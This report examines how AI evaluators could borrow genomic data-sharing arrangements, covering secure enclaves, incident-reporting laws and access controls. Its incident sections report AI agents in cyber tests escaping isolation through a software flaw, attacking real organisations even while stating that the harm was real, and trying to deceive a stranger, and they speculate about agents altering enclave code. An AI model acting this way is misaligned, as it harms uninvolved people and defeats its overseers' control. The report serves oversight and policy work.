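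Manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists physical attacks as outside what AMD's design defends against, so users have to trust whoever hosts the machine not to attempt one, though AMD has begun to address some of them. Software flaws are easier to deal with because the attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, and an evaluator can refuse to use a machine running an outdated version.

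Mistakes in the software around the chip are a more ordinary risk. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of a system that uses AMD and Nvidia enclaves to process private messages with AI. The firm found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protection. It advises other designers never to trust data that the measurement does not cover. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, made these mistakes despite its size, so a small institute would need expert help to avoid them.

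An enclave protects test questions much better than a promise to keep no logs. To copy the questions, a developer would have to tamper with the hardware or find a flaw in the software, and would be unlikely to do either by accident. That is probably enough protection for questions whose main risk is contamination, but it may not be enough for questions about building weapons, because a hostile government might be willing to pay for a physical attack on the hardware.

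### The alternatives

Most outside evaluators use the developer's ordinary interface, sometimes with extra privileges, under a contract. Some developers offer customers a "zero data retention" option, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get it or could check that it works. Some evaluators respond by withholding their best questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set, not the fully private one. Because outside testing has been voluntary, a developer that disliked an evaluator's terms could refuse to be tested. Evaluators may now be in a stronger position. By September 2026, when Brookings, an American think tank, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, the main AI companies had committed to giving evaluators access to their operations.

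Ordinary access also has the advantage of working for the largest models and the longest tests, and a developer who can see the tests may be able to improve them. After an early audit by ARC, now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide most of this help by giving evaluators more information, which would leave the tests independent. They are more sympathetic to the objection that secret tests are hard for the public to scrutinise, and suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping secret only the tests that need it.

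Evaluators can also visit the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that part of an audit team see the most sensitive information on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and staff screening for this purpose. A visit is better for reading internal records and interviewing staff, which an enclave does not help with. But it protects only the developer, because the evaluator has to type her questions into the developer's machines. It also scales badly. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler procedures and technical infrastructure that can grow.

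A neutral organisation could run the test and see both secrets. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this option alongside enclaves. The approach needs no new technology, but the two sides have to find an organisation they both trust, and a single break-in there could expose the weights and the questions.

| Arrangement | Who could see the questions | Who could see the weights | What both sides rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
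| Ordinary access under contract | Evaluator and developer | Developer | The developer's promise not to keep the questions |
| Visit to the developer | Evaluator and developer | Developer, and evaluators if it agrees | A non-disclosure agreement |
| Neutral organisation | Evaluator and the organisation | Developer and the organisation | The organisation's honesty and security |
| Enclave | Evaluator | Developer | The chip maker, the machine's host and the approved software |

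### Proving which model took the test

A double-blind evaluation does not by itself show that the developer loaded the same model it sells to the public. In the Mythos case, outsiders could not tell which configuration ENISA had received. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about the model. A fingerprint of the weights, calculated inside an enclave, would be harder to fake. If both institutes had received the same fingerprint, they would have known they had tested the same weights, without learning anything more about them.

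*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that goes further. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test, and the developer may shrink its model to fit the enclave. The enclave then runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement linking it to the fingerprints of the model and the test. Finally, the developer also runs the public version of the model in an enclave, so a user can check that the model answering her is the one that got the score. No double-blind pilot has included this last step, which would require developers to change how they serve customers.

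The prototype ran in Amazon's enclaves on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. The team tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks.

| Set-up | Speed (tokens per second) | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
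| GPU, full model, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10 per cent and, because it needed a larger machine, roughly doubled the cost. The lack of a GPU accounts for most of the 48-fold difference in cost between the first and last rows. Compression probably explains much of the lower score, so the audit measured a somewhat weaker model than the original. An enclave with a GPU, as in the Gemini tests, removes most of these problems for a model of this size.

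Schnabl and colleagues also considered running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. Outsiders could then believe the result if they trusted any one of the manufacturers, which might appeal to governments that distrust American chip makers. But each extra enclave would hold another copy of the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any enclave could leak them.

### Hospitals that test AI models

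MedPerf, which MLCommons also runs, is the closest link between testing AI and sharing medical data. A company whose model finds tumours in brain scans may want to know whether it works on patients in other countries. The hospitals there have the scans but cannot easily send them abroad. MedPerf uses federated access, so the tests run at the hospitals, much as the Lisbon geneticist's code runs in each country that holds the genomes.

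Suppose the model finds 90 of 100 tumours at one hospital, 180 of 200 at another and 60 of 100 at a third. The hospitals can combine these figures without moving any scans, and get 330 of 400, or 82.5 per cent. The separate figures are more useful, because they show that the model does much worse at the third hospital. The cause may be an older scanner, for example, but only the staff there can find out. Federated testing therefore needs the same local effort as federated genetics.

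The hospitals' scans serve as the private test set, but this design does not hide the model from a hospital that runs it on its own computers. MedPerf has since tested encrypted medical imaging models in Google's Confidential Space, the same enclave service that Google DeepMind used for Gemini. Alexandros Karargyris, the lead author of the 2023 paper on MedPerf, and Rene Kolga, who co-wrote Google's account of the enclave work, both worked on the Gemini tests.

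Using a cloud enclave changes the legal position, though. A hospital would have to send its encrypted scans to the enclave, and its lawyers would have to decide whether the data had then left the hospital. AI evaluators do not have this problem, because their test questions are rarely personal data. But they may have a similar one if a government forbids an institute to send questions about weapons to a foreign cloud.

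### Tests that do not fit yet

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place. One reason is the size of the models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and the H100 in the Gemini tests holds 80. The weights alone would need 13 such chips, which would have to exchange encrypted data constantly. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of this traffic could reveal details of the model.

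More recent evidence suggests that engineers can overcome the problem of size. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave. Because anyone can download GLM-5.1, the trial tested speed but not whether a developer would trust the arrangement with a secret model of that size.

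The trial also tested deeper access, using software from UK AISI that copies out a model's internal activations. With this software running, the enclave made the model 33 to 38 per cent slower, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in normal use. The software slowed the model much more than the enclave did. In one comparison, a task took 0.45 seconds with neither, 1.57 seconds with the software alone and 2.17 seconds with both.

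Developers will also worry about what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators signals from inside the model but not its weights, along with limits on how much data they can take out. If the limit were 10 megabytes per test, copying a model the size of GLM-5.1 at one byte per parameter would take more than 74,000 tests. Such a limit protects the weights well, but a description of the architecture would fit within it, so someone would still have to check what evaluators take out.

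The current procedure is poorly suited to exploratory work because both sides must approve the code before each run. A red-teamer who changed her code 20 times and needed a 28-minute call for each change would spend more than nine hours on approvals. The partners could instead approve a general program that accepts any question she types, as long as it can send the answers only to her. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at once, which is awkward for a test that lasts days and involves staff in Singapore and California.

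Long tests of AI agents are the hardest to run inside an enclave. An agent that looks for security flaws needs tools, other computers to attack and sometimes the internet, while an enclave protects secrets by letting out only the agreed result. Evaluators could put a simulated network inside the enclave, but both sides would then have much more software to review. Evaluators also need to watch the agent and stop it if it misbehaves. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents acted against real people in 2026, then introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. In a double-blind test, only the evaluator could watch the agent, so the developer would have to rely on her to notice trouble, even though it knows the model better.

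Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain such agents. If a model altered its own software, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would shut down. But this would work only if the enclave kept measuring its software throughout the test. They note that someone who can log in to a badly configured enclave can change the code after the enclave has signed its fingerprints, and a capable agent might do the same.

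## How are reports of AI incidents passed between countries?

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents in their hacking tests had acted against real organisations. Testers in other countries needed to know, because many of them run the same models under similar conditions.

How far an incident report travels depends largely on where it is first sent. Some go into public databases, some go to a regulator because the law requires it, and some are shared confidentially between companies. The table shows the main schemes as they stood in early December 2026.

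| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Can the recipient send it abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | The public | None | It is already public |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only to regulators bound by a confidentiality arrangement |
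| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The law lists only American recipients |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | A new state office | 72 hours | The duty starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies, voluntarily | One another | None announced | The Forum has not published the terms |

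### Public databases

The AI Incident Database collects news stories and company statements about harm involving AI. Its entry on the OpenAI case, number 1604, gathers 12 reports and names both OpenAI and Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform that OpenAI's models broke into. Nobody has to contribute, so the database depends on journalists and on what companies choose to announce. Anyone in any country can read it, but it adds little to what they could find with a search engine.

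In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework to make reports easier to compare. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. Governments can choose whether to adopt it for their own schemes, and filling in the form does not send the report anywhere.

### What the European Union requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

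- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving the model.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

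The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets in these reports. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The AI Office therefore can't forward a report to the Canadian or Japanese institute without such an arrangement, although the EU and both institutes belong to the International Network. UK AISI also may not count as a regulator, because it tests models but has no regulatory powers.

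### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Companies and members of the public can file through a confidential portal run by Cal OES, the state emergency office, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

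The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news outlet, noted that even legislators' copies may have sections blacked out. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the permitted recipients as the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. A report might still reach the UK if the federal government passed it on under the two countries' 2024 memorandum. This is an inference from the two texts, and neither government has announced such a transfer.

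The incidents of 2026 probably did not trigger the Californian duty anyway. Most of the law's definitions require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. In the British case, an agent tried and failed to deceive a stranger who maintained a piece of software. OpenAI's models did get past their developer's controls, but by exploiting a software flaw, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deception. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, and such incidents might appear in those summaries.

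New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Before the bill was signed, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that the governor could ask for amendments, which might bring it closer to California's law. She signed an amended version in December 2025. Federal rules may eventually replace both states' reporting requirements. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that California can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own.

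### Exchange between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members were all American companies at the time, so a warning shared under the agreement would not automatically reach a developer in France or China, or any government.

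Companies also pass information to governments directly. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported sharing intelligence on malicious users with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The company is free to decide when sharing is appropriate, and so which countries it informs.

### How the news travelled in 2026

Hugging Face was the first to publish, after detecting and stopping an intruder that appeared to be an AI agent. The agent's source became known only later, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had run on OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test that was supposed to be isolated. A week later OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services, and said it was telling the owners of affected services directly.

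OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The company contacted the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

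UK AISI's security staff spotted unusual traffic on 28 July. The institute warned GitHub, the American platform where its agents had been active, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. The institute published its report on 4 August.

| Route | Example | What reached the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, relayed OpenAI's account on 31 July | An outline of the incident |
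| Regulator's request | The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October | The companies' replies, in confidence |
| Private notice | UK AISI told GitHub before it published | Enough detail to clean up and warn users |
| Private cooperation | Anthropic analysed transcripts of UK AISI's runs | Full records of what the agents did |

Publication was the fastest route and reached the most people. ThaiCERT published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) three days after OpenAI's update. But the publisher decides what to include. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest to protect the organisations involved.

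Early accounts can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its makers intend. It withdrew that judgement in September, because further experiments suggested that the models had discounted clear evidence that their targets were real. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. SB 53 allows a company to amend its report but does not require it to, whereas the EU code requires updates.

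The Commission's requests came later, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported them on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. This suggests that it did not already have full reports under the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research. On 6 December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations. The companies could face fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

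The Commission asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. The public accounts did not show this, because Anthropic had left out the names of the affected organisations. This protected the victims, but it also kept regulators from knowing whether any victims were in their jurisdiction.

The most detailed information passed through the private route. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs of the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the test, and examines one transcript closely and the other eight more briefly. Records of a British government test therefore became available to an American company. The British institute published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October, and each side described the two analyses as independent.

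Having two analyses was useful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. Anthropic had less reason to look for these results, and they matter more to a tester in Seoul or Ottawa.

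### A warning one day earlier

Anthropic had identified its three incidents by Friday 24 July. UK AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and Mythos 5, which had caused one of Anthropic's incidents, took 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued. A two-line alert that Friday, telling other testers that the model had attacked real systems when it had internet access, could have reached the institute before its own agents misbehaved.

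UK AISI might have carried on even after an alert. OpenAI's disclosure was already public, and AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider giving its agents internet access. But an alert about the model it was running would have been harder to dismiss than news about another company's model. AISI's August account does not mention receiving one. None of the laws would have produced such an alert, because they send reports to regulators, which UK AISI is not, and allow days for filing. UK AISI is also not a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

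### Why removing names hides patients better than companies

Genomic data holders replace patients' names with codes because a record without a name could belong to many people. Picking out one of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers would take about 19 yes-or-no facts if each ruled out half of those remaining, since 2^19 is roughly 524,000. Identifying the company behind an unnamed AI incident report would take three such facts if eight companies in the world could have had that kind of incident.

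An ordinary incident report contains more than three such facts. The sentence "In July 2026 a developer found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner" fits only Anthropic, even though it includes no names. Deleting a name later doesn't help much. Anthropic's September introduction refers only to an "evaluation partner", but its July post had already identified the firm as Irregular.

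Aggregate figures have the same weakness. According to a California legislative analysis, from 1 January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report counts two incidents, a developer that filed one will know the other belongs to a competitor. A trusted research environment would normally block a count that small, but applying the same rule to California's report might leave nothing to publish.

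Removing names from reports can hide individuals well when they belong to a large group. The American scheme for confidential reports from pilots does this, and it works partly because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots.

Companies also have a weaker claim to anonymity than patients do. A patient gave her data to help research, while a developer built the product that caused the harm, and a regulator can't supervise a company it can't identify. The better argument for confidentiality is that companies may stop volunteering incidents if each report reaches a regulator that can fine them. This extends a warning from Thurnherr, and from Adan, Guest and Araujo in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, that companies may stop cooperating if institutes share too widely.

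Since removing names won't protect companies, they have to be protected by rules on how the information is used. Financial intelligence units, the government offices that track money laundering, already have such rules. Under the principles of the Egmont Group, their international association, a unit may use information from abroad only for the agreed purpose and needs the sender's consent to pass it on. Adan and colleagues mention financial intelligence as a model for the AI institutes, but they credit the Financial Action Task Force, a standard-setting body, rather than Egmont, whose secure network the units use.

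Reports shared with any recipient should leave out details such as unfixed security flaws and, unless a regulator needs them, the victims' identities. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw its models had used, and then described the incident in general terms.

### A central register or separate records

Developers and institutes could share incidents through a fully federated system, with each keeping its own reports and answering questions about them. Nobody would hold a combined list that a hacker could steal, and each holder could judge every request on its merits.

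A federated query for AI incidents would have worked badly in 2026, because it finds only what the data holder has already recognised. If UK AISI had asked every developer in June whether its agents had attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic would have said no in good faith. Its agents had done so in January and again in April, but nobody had looked. Anthropic looked because it heard that the same thing had happened to somebody else.

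Separate records also make counting unreliable. OpenAI could report the Hugging Face intrusion and its model's part in the British incident. Anthropic could report its four incidents and the British one, and UK AISI could report the British one too. Adding these up gives eight incidents, but there were only six, because the British one is counted three times. The Lisbon geneticist had the same problem with a child who was a patient in two countries.

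The alternative is a central register that holds a short summary of each incident and a reference number, while the full records stay at home. UK AISI's case would need only a few lines, all of them already public:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record holder | UK AISI |
| Discovered | 28 July 2026 |
| What happened | Agents in a hacking test acted against outside people and organisations |
| Models | Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol |
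| Conditions | Internet access on, developers' cyber filters off |
| Harm | None confirmed |
| Status | Contained; investigation open |

A tester who read this would learn which model to worry about and which two settings to check, but nothing about how the agent carried out its attacks. The detailed records, which serve as the test's audit trail, are more like the accounts of break-ins that Thurnherr would keep out of the Network.

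A register would identify the companies, for the reasons above, and some would delay or soften their entries. Members would have to agree whether the EU, which belongs to the Network and also enforces the AI Act, could use an entry as evidence for a fine. A single point of failure is less of a concern than for most archives, because the summaries are short and not very sensitive. Every member could keep a copy, so no government could erase them by closing the host.

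Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a more established Network could have a clearing house for information. They also proposed tiers of membership, with full access for countries that have strong institutes and security. Tiers seem unnecessary for short summaries, because a small institute with one hacking test and an open internet connection needs the warning at least as much as a large one.

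Federation would still be useful for the follow-up. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Other developers could search their own transcripts in a similar way and share only the number of confirmed cases. Anthropic has urged them to do such reviews, but a common search across several companies is still only an idea. Its results would depend on each company's honesty and on how well the search worked, and Anthropic's first attempt shows that a careful search can miss incidents.

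An outside check would help with both problems. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff, with an option to extend. OpenAI is working with METR and another research group, Redwood Research, and UK AISI announced that it also intended to bring in METR. If all three reviews go ahead, METR will have seen confidential records from two American companies and a British government institute, and will be able to compare them, which none of the three can do. A register entry could record whether the organisation has had such an outside review.

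## Which genomic arrangements would work for AI evaluators, and which would not?

The case for borrowing from genomics is an argument by analogy:

1. AI evaluators and genomic researchers both hold sensitive data that rules tie to particular countries.
2. Both learn more by combining results than any one holder could learn alone.
3. Both can send an analysis to the data and receive only the results.
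4. So the arrangements that let genomic researchers share data would also let AI evaluators share theirs.

The conclusion also assumes that the arrangements work in genomics, and that they work because of these similarities and not because of something evaluators lack. The UK Biobank listings cast doubt on the first assumption, because they show that signed agreements and logs can fail together.

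### Are the similarities real?

Both fields hold data tied to particular countries, but European privacy law lets a foreign researcher use a genome if the parties have a legal basis and suitable safeguards, while some evaluation data fall under secrecy rules that make no such allowance. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also allow for testing in classified environments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. An ordinary data access committee could not give a visitor from Singapore access to a classified transcript, whatever her credentials. The first premise therefore supports borrowing genomic arrangements only for unclassified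 work.

Combining data has clearly been useful in genomics. GA4GH cites gnomAD, which publishes how common each variant is across many studies, and ClinVar, which collects laboratories' judgements about which variants cause disease. But both gather contributions in one place and publish them, so they are better evidence for pooling summaries than for federated access. GA4GH also cites Matchmaker Exchange, which passes queries between databases of patients with rare diseases and is closer to what evaluators would need.

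Evaluators also gain from combining results for a different reason than geneticists do. A geneticist studying a rare childhood disease may have too few patients at her own hospital, so she needs data from patients elsewhere. An evaluator who wants a more precise score can usually ask the model more questions, but she can't easily replicate another institute's Kiswahili speakers, attack methods or early access. Other institutes' results are therefore most valuable when they come from different tests, which makes them hard to add together.

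### What counts alone can do

Suppose three institutes test the same model's safeguards and send one another only two numbers each.

| Institute | Answers tested | Harmful answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| B | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| C | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Together | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the total is about 3.6 to 6.3 per cent. ISED recommends publishing such an interval with almost every evaluation, but this one is valid only if the institutes asked comparable questions and graded the answers the same way.

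If their graders differ, the 4.8 per cent means little. A's grader may miss half the harmful answers, in which case A really had 24 of them and the true rate is 6 per cent everywhere. Or A's grader may be accurate while half the answers that B and C flagged were harmless, in which case the true rate is 3 per cent everywhere. The counts fit either explanation, but all the graders could also be accurate, since chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in eleven.

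The institutes could remove much of the doubt by also running their graders on a common set of answers that people had already judged. Each would learn its grader's detection rate (the share of harmful answers it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless answers it flags). It could then correct its result with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

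If A's grader catches 60 per cent of harmful answers and has no false alarms, its 3 per cent becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.6, or 5 per cent. If B's grader catches all harmful answers but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, its 6 per cent becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.99, which is also about 5 per cent. The common set would have to be large, because when harm is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can distort the result. A grader that flags 3 per cent of harmless answers would produce a 3 per cent harm rate for a model that never misbehaves. Automated graders disagreed with people on about a quarter of tasks in the Network's agent exercise, so grader error is a practical worry.

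Counts are more reliable when one institute compares its own results over time. If A asks the model's next version the same questions, uses the same grader and finds 32 harmful answers in 400, the rise from 3 to 8 per cent is very probably real, even if both figures are too low. But no count shows how bad the answers were. The 48 could all be crude jokes, or one could be a working method for breaking into a hospital's network.

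### Who controls the analysis?

Evaluators can in principle send analysis to the data, but they have analysed one another's transcripts by exchanging the files. Their joint exercises show that an institute can take part in a test without controlling much of it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each of the Network's ten members did in the three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent tests, but the reports do not show it running a model in any exercise. They do not show Canada running one either, so a lack of national wealth can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

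Federated access would give a visiting institute more control than this, because the visitor writes the analysis. The data holder would still decide who may visit, what may leave and when access ends. A medical study that Adan and colleagues also examined shows that participants can do little more than supply data. Hospitals in five African countries provided fetal ultrasound scans for research led from Barcelona, and their staff were credited for collecting images, not for designing the study or analysing the data. The analysis ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, so expensive hardware was not the obstacle. A secure platform in London would not help an institute that has nobody trained to write the analysis. For joint tests, Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work.

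### Five differences

Genomic data holders depend on patients' consent, while AI institutes depend on permission from the company whose model they tested. A patient typically agrees to a broad area of research and has no stake in a particular result, but a company may lose sales because of one. Permission codes can record both kinds of agreement. Rahimzadeh and colleagues think DUO could describe the permitted uses of many kinds of scientific data, and know of a biobank that uses it for physical samples. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (van der Meer, Hesam and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar codes for Dutch social science data, some of which are sensitive because of copyright or commercial value. An institute could likewise get a company's permission once, in broad categories, before testing starts. That would make permission easier to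 record, but the risk of losing sales would still give the company a reason to refuse.

Geneticists mostly want averages over many people, so a platform can give them what they need while withholding every individual record. For a red-teamer, the most useful item in a collection may be a single transcript of a successful attack, which is also the most dangerous item to release. Many questions about transcripts concern frequencies, though, such as which subjects or languages cause the most failures, and a platform could answer those without releasing the transcripts. Institutes already send the full attacks to developers, which need them most. An institute that wants to study the attack itself is harder to accommodate, and genomic platforms offer little guidance on how to do so.

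Evaluation data also has far fewer holders. GA4GH's standards are worth the effort because more than a thousand committees need to recognise one another's decisions, whereas the International Network has ten members. Ten institutes do not need a passport system, but they would benefit from a common contract, since separate agreements between every pair would number 45. Britain already has agreements with the United States and Singapore, and in May 2026 it agreed a third with Australia, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. A single point of entry can also save time. Van der Meer and colleagues report that Findata, Finland's permit authority, cut the wait for data from several sources from as much as 14 months to a few months. In a small group, however, one refusal, from CAISI for instance, could remove a large share of the most valuable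 results.

Genomes stay useful for decades, but AI models soon go out of date. Mythos Preview was less than five months old when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. If a request took two to three months, as simple requests for cancer genomes did in 2019, an evaluator might receive data on a model that few people still used. Institutes could shorten the wait by approving each partner once a year and reviewing individual projects quickly. They could also share older transcripts more freely once the developer has fixed the weaknesses those transcripts reveal. Evaluators would therefore need a code for the date when permission begins, in addition to DUO's existing code for the date when it ends.

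The hardest difference to overcome is that genomic researchers often have to share their data. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* points out that NIH requires the researchers it funds to make their data available through controlled access. No funder has that power over the leading AI developers, and CAISI's agreements with them are voluntary. Governments fund their own institutes, so they could require the institutes to keep test records in a common format and to answer partners' queries unless a stated exception applied. This would cover the institutes' records but not the companies' models. Thurnherr notes that institutes would depend less on the companies' goodwill if they gained the power to compel information.

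### Controlling access to dangerous biological data

Data can be dangerous without being private, and a 2026 proposal would apply genomic-style controls to such data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting new data about viruses by how much they could help an AI model design a more harmful virus. They say they drew on work about protecting private data, including the paper that introduced GA4GH passports. A version for a wider audience, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), appeared in Science in February. Jassi Pannu, who worked on both, told Axios that the concern was specialised models that learn from DNA, not ordinary chatbots (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

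| Level | Data | Who may use them | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users under managed access | Logs, alerts for unusual use, download limits |
| 2 | Data on how animal viruses cross between species | Users with verified identities | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help to trace a leak |
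| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses spread, cause severe illness or evade immunity | Users with approval for a stated use | Trusted research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | Data on virus variants made more dangerous than natural ones | Users who have passed advance screening | As for level 3, plus facial recognition |

There is some evidence that controlling data would help. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's colleagues trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting which coronavirus variants evade immunity. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering training data worked well for open-weight protein models but might not withstand further training. Someone who has the missing data may therefore be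 able to undo the safeguard.

Keeping the software secret may not be enough either. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions, with training data supplied. The agents came close to the original on a tool that designs protein sequences and matched or beat published results on one that generates molecules, but none clearly succeeded on a third. Similarly, if an institute withholds a red-teaming attack but describes it in detail, a capable agent might reconstruct it. ISED suggests that evaluators share how they built and validated dangerous datasets, with some invented examples in place of the real contents.

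The proposal also tries to fix faults in the genomic system. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that NIH's committees can take months and that researchers have almost no way to appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and rules that bind all scientists, including those without government grants. They would give the task to an independent board because NIH is both the main funder of the research and its regulator. Their output check would look for dangerous sequences and instructions as well as patients' details.

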